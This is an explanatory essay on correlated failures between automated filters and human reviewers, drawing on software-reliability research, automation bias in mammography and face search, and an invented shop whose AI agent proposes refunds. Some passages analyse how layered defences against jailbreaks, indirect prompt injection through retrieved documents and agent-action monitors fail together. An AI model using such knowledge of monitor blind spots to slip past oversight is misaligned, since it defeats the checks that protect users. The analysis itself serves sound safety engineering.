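# Do automated filters and human reviewers fail independently? Layered safeguards under time pressure

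## What a filter and a reviewer add to each other

Many systems that must prevent harm use two checks, an automated filter and a human reviewer. The filter is a program that labels each case as harmful or harmless. It may use hand-written rules, a classifier trained on past examples, or a language model acting as judge. The reviewer examines a case and can stop it or let it pass. A case is whatever the two have to judge, such as a message, an image, a sensor alarm or an action that software proposes to take. Both checks make mistakes. Designers pair them in the hope that they make different mistakes, so that the reviewer catches most of the harmful cases the filter misses.

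The example in this section is invented, including its figures. An online shop lets an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions) manage its customers' accounts. The agent reads incoming emails and proposes actions, such as refunding an order, changing a delivery address or sending someone a copy of their purchase history. Most of the proposals are fine, but some would send money or personal data to the wrong person, because a fraudster wrote the email or the agent misread it. Before an action takes effect, a filter scores it on things like the amount, the age of the account and the wording of the request, and an employee can approve or reject it.

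Each safeguard in a layered system is usually called a layer. A miss is a harmful case that a layer lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it treats as harmful. The two errors trade off. For example, a filter that blocks every proposed refund has no misses, but it also blocks every legitimate refund.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 harmful actions over a year. The filter misses 50 of them, or 5%. A reviewer who works through the same 1,000 alone, without seeing the filter's labels, misses 100, or 10%. The shop wants to know the joint miss rate, the share of harmful actions that every layer misses, but it can't be calculated from the two separate rates alone.

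### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

Safety engineers call the stacking of imperfect safeguards defence in depth. The best-known picture of it comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Human error* (Reason, 2000) described high-technology systems as having many defensive layers: engineered ones such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and control-room operators, and procedures. He compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. One hole rarely does damage because the next slice covers it, but harm gets through when the holes in many slices briefly line up. AI policy has adopted both the strategy and the picture. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its second key update, observes that developers combine several safeguards because each technique has limits, and illustrates this with a Swiss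 cheese diagram.

The Swiss cheese diagram does not make clear why holes line up. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes them as opening at random and aligning by chance, the reading that makes extra slices look most valuable. But one cause can open holes in two slices at once, and the diagram does not show such causes. Reason's diagrams of the 1990s did include causes behind the failures, but Perneger points out that the 2000 version dropped them. Perneger also asked safety and quality professionals what the parts of the diagram represented. Of the 85 who said they knew the model well, 76 chose plugging a hole as a way to make care safer and only 27 chose adding a slice, although the model allows for both. The respondents were volunteers, so the exact shares mean little, but people who use the diagram evidently do not always interpret it the same way.

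Nuclear engineers are stricter and make independence part of the definition of defence in depth. *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), by an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, quotes the agency's principle of "consecutive and independent levels of protection" that would all have to fail before anyone came to harm. It also reports that experience since the 1990s has shown a need for more independence between the levels in practice. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, similarly says that safeguards should rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or faulty learned component cannot defeat them all. Independence is not enough by itself. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection around the particle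 collider at CERN, says layers should also cover the routes by which harm can arrive, reveal their own hidden faults and act fast enough.

### When miss rates multiply

Independence has an exact meaning. Two layers fail independently if one layer's failure leaves the probability of the other's failure unchanged. Under that condition the miss rates multiply:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(reviewer misses)

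For the shop, this gives 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the filter and the reviewer both miss 5 in 1,000 harmful cases. The filter misses 50, and the reviewer misses a tenth of those, the same share they would miss of any other 50 harmful cases.

This rule is appealing because multiplying the miss rates of a few mediocre layers gives a low combined miss rate. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026), users try to talk a chatbot out of its instructions. The example assumes, for illustration, that the model refuses 60% of these attacks, a classifier on the incoming message catches 70%, and a filter on the answer catches 50%. The share that gets through falls from 40% with the model alone to 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% with all three.

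The same model includes a second kind of attack, in which the hostile instruction is inside a document that the chatbot retrieves. The classifier checks only incoming messages, not that document, so adding it lowers the attack's success rate only from 80% to 76%. The layers' rates can still be multiplied, but the classifier contributes a factor close to one. A layer's average performance is a poor guide to how well it stops an attack in text it doesn't check.

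Analyses of real designs use the rule too. *CivicShield* (2026), which proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots, multiplies the estimated probabilities that an attack gets past each layer, including 30% for a filter that classifies the user's intent. It then increases the result because layers that interpret text in similar ways tend to fail on the same attack.

The rule that holds whether or not the layers are independent looks almost the same:

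P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the filter missed)

How much the reviewer adds depends on the last term, the reviewer's performance on the 50 cases that got past the filter. Those cases may be quite unlike the other 950. The table keeps the filter at 50 misses and the reviewer at 100, and varies only which cases the reviewer misses.

| Reviewer's miss rate on the 50 cases the filter missed | Joint misses | Reviewer's misses among the other 950 | Reviewer's misses in total |
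|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% (independence) | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In the bottom row, the reviewer misses everything the filter missed, so together they let through 50 harmful cases, the same number as the filter alone. Testing each layer separately would give the same miss rates, 5% and 10%, in every row, so those tests would not show whether the reviewer catches nine tenths of the filter's misses or none of them.

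The top row shows the case a designer would want, in which the reviewer is good at exactly what the filter is bad at. This is possible in principle, and it would make the pair better than independence predicts. But the evidence from purely automatic stacks is less encouraging. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) summarises an earlier test of seven defences against attempts to make a language model break its rules. More attacks got past the layers together than multiplying their separate miss rates predicted. With a person in the stack, the joint miss rate can rise because some cases are hard for both layers, because the filter's label sways the reviewer, because time runs short, or because one event weakens both.

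A weaker condition is conditional independence, which means independence among cases of the same kind or in the same conditions. Suppose the shop sorts its harmful cases into false refund claims and attempted account takeovers. The two layers are conditionally independent given the kind of case if, within each kind, the reviewer is equally likely to miss a case whether or not the filter missed it. Their misses can still be correlated overall. If both layers miss takeovers more often than refund claims, a case the filter missed is more likely to be a takeover, so the reviewer is more likely to miss it too. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives the right joint rate within each kind, but multiplying their overall averages gives too low a figure.

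### Who sees which cases, and who decides

So far we have assumed that the reviewer sees every case, but in many deployments nobody reviews the cases the filter passes. The errors a second layer can catch depend first on which cases reach it and what it is able to do.

To compare arrangements, the shop also needs figures for harmless cases. Suppose there are 100,000 of them alongside the 1,000 harmful ones. The filter wrongly flags 2,000 harmless cases, and the reviewer, working alone, would wrongly reject 1,000. To isolate the effect of the arrangement, the table assumes that the filter and reviewer err independently on both harmful and harmless cases, and that the reviewer judges as well in every arrangement as alone.

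| Arrangement | Harmful cases that pass | Harmless cases stopped | Cases the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 50 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Reviewer alone | 100 | 1,000 | 101,000 |
| Both see every case, and either can stop it | 5 | 2,980 | 101,000 |
| Reviewer sees only flagged cases and can clear them | 145 | 20 | 2,950 |
| Reviewer sees every case with the filter's label and alone decides | 5 to 145 | 20 to 2,980 | 101,000 |
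| Filter blocks what it flags, and the reviewer audits a tenth of the rest | 46 to 50 | 2,000 to 2,100 | about 9,800 |

When either layer can stop a case, a harmful action has to get past both. The multiplication rule describes this arrangement, which is the only one in the table that reliably reduces missed harmful actions to 5. But it also combines the false alarms of both layers, 2,000 from the filter and 1,000 from the reviewer, for a total of 2,980 after subtracting the 20 they share. Darapaneni and colleagues find the same effect in their model chatbot, where filters on the incoming message and the answer together block 4.9% of legitimate requests. The labour required is an even bigger drawback. Somebody has to read all 101,000 proposals, or at least the 98,050 that the filter did not flag, to find the 50 harmful ones it missed.

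That workload is why a shop might send the reviewer only the flagged cases and let them clear the ones that look harmless. It sounds like the same pair of safeguards. But the 50 harmful cases that the filter missed never reach the reviewer's screen, so all 50 pass. Of the 950 that it caught, the reviewer mistakes a tenth for false alarms and releases them:

50 + 0.10 × 950 = 50 + 95 = 145

So 145 harmful actions go through, nearly three times as many as if the filter had blocked everything it flagged, because a mistake by either layer is now enough to let one pass. Review in this arrangement cuts false alarms from 2,000 to 20, but it cannot reduce misses.

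The result does not depend on the errors being independent. Suppose the reviewer's mistakes overlap as much as possible with the filter's, so that 50 of the reviewer's 100 misses are cases the filter never flags. The reviewer then wrongly releases 50 flagged cases instead of 95, and the total falls from 145 to 100. Overlap therefore helps here, although it badly weakens the first arrangement, but the total is still double what the filter alone lets through. A more sensitive filter would not solve the problem either. If it missed only 10 harmful cases and the errors were independent, the total would be 10 + 0.10 × 990 = 109. Even if it missed none, the reviewer would still wrongly release 100.

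The reviewer may still reduce misses indirectly, by making a strict filter tolerable. The comparison with the filter alone assumes that the shop could accept 2,000 wrongly blocked customers, and perhaps it couldn't. Without a reviewer to sort out the false alarms, it might have to loosen the filter until it missed, say, 200 harmful cases, and 145 is an improvement on that. But the shop still can't claim that a person checks the harmful cases the filter lets through.

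Some organisations want a person to make every decision and use the filter only as an adviser. The reviewer sees each proposal with the filter's label beside it, and only the reviewer can stop it. Here the outcome depends on what the reviewer does with the label:

- A reviewer who ignores it lets 100 harmful cases pass, and the filter might as well not exist.
- One who follows it every time lets 50 pass, and the reviewer might as well not exist.
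- One who rejects whatever the filter flags, and also searches the unflagged cases with full attention, gets down to 5.
- One who takes "harmless" as settled and saves their scepticism for the flags ends up at 145, the same as if the unflagged cases had never reached the screen.

These four reviewers look identical on an organisation chart. The shop can't tell which of them it has hired from the reviewer's 10% miss rate, because that rate was measured without the label in view. Most real reviewers will fall somewhere in between.

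In the last arrangement, the filter blocks the proposals it flags, and the reviewer audits a sample of the rest. A one-in-ten sample is about 9,800 proposals. It will contain about 5 of the 50 harmful proposals the filter missed, and the reviewer will recognise 4 or 5 of those. If the audit happens before the actions take effect, the number of harmful proposals that pass drops from 50 to about 46. All 50 pass if it happens afterwards, as it easily may when refunds go out within minutes.

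This audit provides little protection, but the shop can use it to estimate how many problems the filter misses. Finding four or five in a tenth of the cases suggests about 45 in total, and correcting for the reviewer's own 10% miss rate raises the estimate to the true figure of 50. This correction assumes that the reviewer is as good at catching the filter's misses as at catching other problems. A reviewer who misses whatever the filter missed will go through all 9,800 proposals, find nothing wrong, and report that the filter is working perfectly.

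## Cases that are hard for both layers

A reviewer can miss the same cases as the filter without seeing its labels, because some cases are hard for anyone. Suppose a fraudster has taken over a customer's email account and asks the shop for a refund to a new card. The message comes from the right address and may read as if the real customer wrote it. The filter and the employee both have little evidence of fraud, so both may let the refund through without either influencing the other.

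Reliability engineers studied this problem in software in the 1980s. To guard against programming mistakes, several teams would write the same program separately, and the system would run all the versions and compare their outputs. Engineers used or proposed this method, called multi-version programming, for aircraft flaps, railway signals and the shutdown of nuclear reactors. The claim that it would be very reliable depended on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently.

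### Two layers of the same kind

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that assumption is unlikely to hold. They imagined all the programs that programmers might write to one specification and defined θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that would fail on input x. If θ(x) is high, most programmers would get x wrong.

The same description fits reviewers. Let θ(x) be the proportion of reviewers who would miss the harmful case x. Pick two reviewers at random and put them in separate rooms. On that one case they fail independently, so the probability that both miss it is θ(x) squared. The joint miss rate is the average of this over all the harmful cases that arrive:

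P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average miss rate, so the first term is what the joint miss rate would be if the two layers failed independently. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. It is never negative, so the joint miss rate is never below the first term. The two are equal only if all cases are equally hard.

As with the shop's refund claims and account takeovers, a case that one reviewer misses is more likely to be a hard one, so the other reviewer is more likely to miss it too. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26.

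That gap is small because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. It can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the others. A randomly chosen program then fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but the correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. The second program prevents only about a third of the first one's failures. So a low failure rate isn't evidence of independence, and may even be a reason to doubt it if the failures come from a small set of inputs that nearly everyone gets wrong.

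Adding more layers of the same kind helps less than expected, for the same reason. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average 2 times in 10,000. To bring the failure probability below one in a billion, a majority vote would need five programs if they failed independently, but seventeen with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. On inputs that more than half the population gets wrong, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely. For example, if a fraud fools 60% of reviewers, a panel of nine deciding by majority would miss it more often than a panel of three.

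These results are averages over pairs drawn at random. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may happen to fail on entirely separate inputs. The same may be true of a shop's two reviewers, but the shop would need evidence about those two to know it, and putting them in separate rooms doesn't provide that evidence.

### When the layers are built differently

A filter and a reviewer do not come from the same population, so a case that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions produced by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function. With θF for the filter and θR for the reviewer, the formula becomes:

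P(both miss) = E[θF] × E[θR] + Cov(θF, θR)

The covariance is positive if cases that are harder than average for the filter also tend to be harder than average for the reviewer, and negative if they tend to be easier for the reviewer. If it is zero, the probability that both miss a case is the product of their miss rates. Littlewood and Miller conclude that sufficiently different methods could in theory fail together less often than independent ones. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) apply the same formula to a person and a machine, in a model of doctors who read X-rays with the help of a detection program.

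The shop's figures show how much the covariance matters. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 harmful cases are easy and 100 are hard, and the filter and the reviewer miss cases independently within each group.

| | 900 easy cases | 100 hard cases | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses | 9 (1%) | 41 (41%) | 50 (5%) |
| Reviewer misses | 45 (5%) | 55 (55%) | 100 (10%) |
| Both miss | 0.45 | 22.55 | 23 (2.3%) |

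The overall miss rates are still 5% for the filter and 10% for the reviewer, but 23 cases get past both layers, 4.6 times the 5 expected if the layers failed independently. The covariance accounts for the other 18. Of the 50 cases the filter misses, 41 are hard, so the reviewer does much worse on them than on harmful cases in general, missing 46% instead of 10%.

Almost all the joint misses are hard cases, so making the reviewer better at easy cases barely reduces them. Suppose the shop trains its reviewer until they never miss an easy case. The reviewer's miss rate falls from 10% to 5.5%, but the number of cases that both layers miss only falls from 23.0 to 22.6.

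A filter that misses more cases on its own can still let fewer through when combined with a reviewer. A replacement filter that missed 10% of the easy cases but only 5% of the hard ones would miss 95 cases in total, nearly twice as many as the old filter. Together with the original reviewer, though, it would let through about 7 cases instead of 23. Strigini and colleagues similarly argue that a detection program that is especially good at the cases people find hardest could be very useful even if it is much worse at most other cases.

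So far, the same 100 cases have been hard for both layers. Suppose instead that each layer has 100 hard cases, with the same miss rates as before, but only some of these cases are hard for both.

| Cases that are hard for both layers | Cases both miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.6 times |
| 10 | 5 | equal |
| 50 | 13 | 2.6 times |
| 100 | 23 | 4.6 times |

The filter and the reviewer fail independently only if their hard cases overlap no more than they would by chance. Here, that means only a tenth of the filter's hard cases can also be hard for the reviewer, so half is far too many.

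Two layers can in theory do better than independence, but it would be strange to assume they do without measuring. It would require a negative covariance between their miss probabilities. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which applies the formula to AI models that write and check software, Ghanem (2026) shows that the covariance can't be negative if cases vary in some underlying difficulty and neither layer's miss probability falls as that difficulty rises. Blur in a photograph and missing details in an email are plausible examples, since both make the job harder for people and programs alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* also describes a non-negative covariance as likely for software versions.

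### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million.

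Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000, and even the worst program passed more than 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed, and on two of those tests eight did. If the programs had failed independently, the published failure rates imply that there would have been about 126 tests with multiple failures. Knight and Leveson calculated that the actual count was 100.51 standard deviations above the number predicted under independence. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

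Some pairs of programs were much worse than you would expect from the total. One program from Virginia failed 323 times in the million tests, and a program from California failed on all 323 as well. The California program failed 936 times, so if the two had failed independently, they would have failed together about once in three million tests. The California program gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, but as a backup it would have caught none of the Virginia program's failures.

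Contact between the students is unlikely to explain the shared faults, which turned up at both universities, some 3,000 miles apart. When the experimenters asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were similar, as one would expect if some parts were hard for everyone.

The faults were often mistakes of understanding. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programs shared a different mistake, in comparing angles, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. Programs that share a mistake therefore don't always fail together, and Knight and Leveson later found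 that seemingly unrelated faults, in quite different parts of the programs, could also produce failures on the same inputs. A filter and a reviewer may likewise fail on the same cases even if their errors have different explanations, so the shop has to check whether the errors overlap.

A second version still helps. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three of these programs, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, although some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. They also describe an earlier experiment with professional programmers, in which a second version masked about 70% of the failures the first would have had alone. That is a large benefit, but a designer who assumed independence would have expected far more.

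The experiment provoked a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the problem was too small, the testing was inadequate and the student programmers worked too casually. They suggested that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiment, in which only one pair among the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted was identical.

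In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that independence is a property of failures, and that the Los Angeles group had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 tests. Its results also rejected independence, even though its programmers had followed a method close to the one the critics recommended and one of the critics had taken part. This is one side's account of the dispute, but it is hard to see how the critics could answer the statistical point, since a low number of identical faults does not show that programs fail independently.

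The critics had a better point when they questioned whether the result carries over to larger programs written by professionals. Knight and Leveson had conceded much of this from the start, claiming only that independence failed for the problem they had set. It is unclear how large the effect would be elsewhere, but newer work suggests that it is not limited to students in the 1980s. According to Ghanem, two preprints from 2026 repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers and again found that many failures coincided.

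In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent when the required reliability is extremely high. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak to make it an axiom. The shop has an easier task because, with miss rates of 5% and 10%, it can hope to collect enough misses to count how many coincide.

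### Do people and machines find the same cases hard?

An obvious objection is that Knight and Leveson's programmers were all people with similar training and similar misconceptions, whereas a filter and a person work in different ways. The shop's filter can compare a delivery address with thousands of others in a moment, but it may not detect that a customer asking for a refund on a broken kettle never bought one. An employee would notice that at once but would not remember an address from a fraud two years ago. If most misses are like these, different cases are hard for each layer, and the covariance may be close to zero.

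Reviewers make many errors that have little to do with the case, such as clicking the wrong button or losing concentration. These raise a reviewer's average miss rate, but if they are equally likely on every case, they add nothing to the covariance. Two reviewers with the same 10% miss rate can therefore add very different amounts of protection. If one reviewer's misses are all random slips, the filter and that reviewer will both miss only the 5 cases that independence predicts. If the other reviewer misses cases because they are deceptive, the number that reviewer and the filter both miss may be several times higher.

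The best support for the argument among recent measurements comes from a test of two kinds of software. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports how a set of 174 text-matching rules and a language model acting as judge handled 560 harmful actions proposed by AI agents. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and the judge missed 10.5%, so if their failures were independent, both would miss about 1.4%. Both missed 7 actions, or 1.3%. The paper found no such independence between two language-model judges, so a difference in method does seem to help. But nobody was trying to evade the layers in this test. On a separate set of harder cases, where every layer missed most of the actions, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about halfway between the level expected from independence and complete overlap.

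This comparison is not enough to conclude that a filter and a person fail independently, because none of the layers was a person. A language model is only closer to one than a list of patterns is, because it interprets text. The comparison also applies less to filters that work more like human readers. A modern filter may itself be a language model, or it may be a classifier trained on reviewers' past decisions, which may learn to pass the same cases that reviewers tend to pass.

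Some cases are also hard because information is missing, and then it hardly matters whether a person or a machine is checking. In the hijacked email account, the evidence of fraud might be a login from an unfamiliar country. If neither the filter nor the employee can see the login records, a better filter or a more careful employee won't help much, but giving one of them access to the records might. Both layers can also miss a message from a fraudster who knows that a program and a person will read it and writes it to look ordinary to both.

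### Lookalikes in a face search

Face recognition shows how a machine can select the cases that are hardest for the human reviewer. In a typical search, a program compares a photograph of an unknown person with a large database and returns the most similar faces. An examiner then decides whether any of them is the same person. If the right person isn't in the database, every face on the list is wrong, and the examiner is the last safeguard against a false identification. In this example, a miss means that a layer accepts a wrong face.

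Suppose, again with invented figures, that the program wrongly accepts one in 100,000 pairs of different people and the database contains a million photographs. A search for somebody who is not in the database will return about 10 wrong faces. Suppose also that the examiner, tested on random pairs of strangers, wrongly accepts 1% of them. If the program and the examiner fail independently, the examiner will accept one of the program's wrong faces about once in every ten such searches.

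But most random pairs of strangers look nothing alike, while the ten faces on the list are the closest the program could find among a million. If the examiner wrongly accepts 30% of lookalikes, they will accept an average of three wrong faces per search, thirty times the prediction. Enlarging the database makes this worse because it adds more lookalikes, even though the program and the examiner remain just as accurate on any given pair of faces.

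How much an examiner's errors overlap with the program's depends on why the program made a mistake. If it matched two faces because the lighting or pose was similar, an examiner might see immediately that one man is twenty years older than the other. If the two people really do look alike, or the photograph is too blurred to show where they differ, the examiner is likely to make the same mistake. Comparing the average accuracy of examiners and programs doesn't show which case is more common. That requires testing both on the same pairs of photographs, most importantly the program's own false matches, mixed with enough true matches that an examiner can't score well by rejecting every pair.

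## How the filter's verdict changes the reviewer's judgement

Some cases are hard for both layers even if the reviewer never sees the filter's label. In most workplaces, however, the reviewer does see the filter's label, which can lead them to repeat its mistakes. An employee at the shop may skim a refund request because the filter marked it harmless, or notice that the new card looks odd but decide it can't matter much because the filter didn't flag it.

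Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow an automatic aid's wrong advice or to overlook problems the aid did not flag. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, researchers first described the bias in aviation and later in medicine. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, as when the employee approves an account takeover that the filter didn't flag. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, such as by rejecting a genuine refund because the filter flagged it. Omission errors raise the joint miss rate because they happen on harmful cases that the filter has already missed. In a commission error, the reviewer repeats the filter's false alarm.

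### A reviewer who copies the filter 30% of the time

Suppose the shop's reviewer copies the filter's label on a random 30% of cases and judges the rest as before, independently of the filter. On the copied cases the reviewer misses whatever the filter misses, which is 5%. On the others the reviewer misses the usual 10%.

P(reviewer misses) = 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.085

P(both miss) = 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0185

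Copying the filter lowers the reviewer's own miss rate from 10% to 8.5%, because the filter is better than the reviewer on average. But the joint miss rate rises from 0.5% to 1.85%, because every miss the reviewer copies is one the filter has already made. Of the 50 harmful cases that the filter misses, the reviewer used to catch 45. Now the reviewer copies the filter on 15 of them and catches 90% of the other 35, or 31.5.

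Whether this change helps the shop depends on who can stop a case. The number of harmful cases that get through falls from 100 to 85 if the reviewer alone decides, but rises from 5 to 18.5 if either layer can stop a case.

| Share of cases the reviewer copies | Harmful cases that pass if only the reviewer can stop them | Harmful cases that pass if either layer can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 5 |
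| 10% | 95 | 9.5 |
| 30% | 85 | 18.5 |
| 50% | 75 | 27.5 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 |

False alarms change in the opposite direction. When the reviewer alone decides, 30% copying increases the number of harmless cases rejected from 1,000 to 1,300, because the shop's filter raises more false alarms than its reviewer does. When either layer can stop a case, the total falls from 2,980 to 2,686, because more of the reviewer's false alarms are on cases the filter has already flagged.

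The shop could easily misread these figures. If it tests its reviewer with the labels on the screen, it will measure a miss rate of 8.5% and conclude that the reviewer has improved. If it then multiplies that by the filter's 5%, it will expect about 4 joint misses in 1,000, slightly fewer than before, but the actual number is more than four times as high.

Copying the filter's verdict helps only if the filter is more accurate than the reviewer working alone. With a filter that missed 20% of harmful cases, the same reviewer would miss 130 instead of 100. Real reviewers also don't copy at random. They probably rely on the filter's label most when they are unsure, so the damage depends on how accurate the filter is on those cases.

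### A model of a reader and a machine

Strigini and colleagues built a model that allows for such differences between cases. Their example is breast screening, in which a trained reader examines X-ray images called mammograms and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A computer-aided detection program marks suspicious-looking places on the image. Its designers meant it only to point out features that readers might overlook. The reader was supposed to study the whole image first, then check the marks and decide.

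If readers really worked like that, a cancer would go unnoticed only if the reader and the program both overlooked it. Strigini and colleagues doubted that they do. Noticing a spot and judging it are not clearly separate steps, and a reader may judge the same spot differently depending on whether the program marked it. Their model therefore makes no assumption about how the program affects the reader:

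P(reader misses) = P(reader misses | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(reader misses | machine misses) × P(machine misses)

The vertical bar means "given that". Because all these probabilities vary with the kind of case, the formula applies to each class of cases x separately, and the overall rate is an average weighted by how common each class is. The important quantity is the difference that the machine's failure makes:

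t(x) = P(reader misses | machine misses) − P(reader misses | machine succeeds)

With it, the reader's miss rate for class x becomes:

P(reader misses) = P(reader misses | machine succeeds) + P(machine misses) × t(x)

The reviewer does equally well whether or not the filter fails if t(x) is 0, and is right exactly when the filter is right if t(x) is 1. The shop's reviewer, who copies 30% of the filter's labels, misses 37% of the cases the filter missed and 7% of those it caught. The difference, 0.30, equals the share of labels copied.

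Improving the filter shrinks only the second term in the formula, so the first term sets a minimum miss rate unless reviewers also change. For the copying reviewer, that minimum is 7%. If that reviewer alone decides, 70 of the 1,000 harmful cases will pass even with a filter that never misses.

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented but realistic figures, all for patients who have cancer.

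| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers | 90% | 10% |
| Machine misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses if the machine succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses if the machine misses | 18% | 90% |
| t(x) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader misses overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

The reader's miss rate over all cancers is 0.189. If the designers made the machine ten times less likely to miss an easy cancer, that rate would fall only to 0.187. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 0.171. The machine misses more easy cancers than difficult ones because easy ones are so common, so the first improvement removes about 57 of the machine's misses per 1,000 cancers and the second only 37. But readers find most easy cancers whether or not the machine does, so the first prevents about 2 of the reader's misses per 1,000 cancers and the second about 18. Even a perfect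 machine would lower the reader's miss rate only to 0.166.

Averaging over the classes gives a formula with a covariance in it:

P(reader misses) = E[P(reader misses | machine succeeds)] + P(machine misses) × E[t] + Cov(P(machine misses), t)

The covariance is positive if the machine fails most often on the cases where its failures affect the reader most. In the example, the three terms are 0.166, 0.009 and 0.014. Someone who knew only the averages would leave out the last term, predict a miss rate of 0.175, and overlook more than half of the harm caused by the machine's misses.

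t(x) can be high even if the filter's label doesn't influence the reviewer, because a class can mix easy cases, which both find, with hard ones, which both miss. In the shop's example with easy and difficult cases, the filter and the reviewer worked separately, yet the reviewer missed 46% of the cases that the filter missed and only 8% of those it caught. The difference of 0.38 is larger than the copying reviewer's 0.30. To find out what the label does, an experimenter has to compare people's judgements of the same cases with and without it.

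The floor also depends on readers behaving the same way after the machine improves. They might become less attentive as they learn to trust it, which would raise the floor. Sánchez describes one sign of this in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Before their clinics introduced a detection program, nineteen experienced doctors in Poland found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unassisted examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the program. This before-and-after comparison covers a short period, so differences between the patients could also explain the drop.

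### Cancers that the program left unmarked

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what happens when the detection program fails. The study used 60 sets of mammograms, 30 with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that a program of the time had missed. Of these, the program had marked only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on 9. Twenty readers judged the cases with the program's marks, and 19 others later judged the same cases without the marks.

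| Program's output on the cancer | Number of cancers | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Overall, readers with the program recalled 52% of the cancers, against 68% for readers without it. Even the unaided readers missed more than half of the cancers the program left unmarked, so these were clearly hard for both people and the program. Readers who saw the program's blank output missed 79% of them, and the increase looks like automation bias.

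Alberdi and colleagues added the second group after running the first, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with the program also did somewhat worse on the cancers it had marked correctly, and they wrongly recalled fewer healthy patients, 10% against 14%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both would fit a group that was more reluctant to recall anyone. Such reluctance can't easily explain why the gap was so much wider for unmarked cancers (25 percentage points) than for correctly marked ones (9). The gap for unmarked cancers also remained when Alberdi and colleagues excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the images. Readers then recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the program and 54% without it.

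There are two plausible explanations for the extra misses. Readers may have cut their search short when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something doubtful and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. The second would mean they used the program to help judge what they saw, which it was not designed for. That would not be unreasonable, because an earlier evaluation had found that the program put about two marks on the average case, most of them on nothing important, so a case with no marks was unusual and probably healthy.

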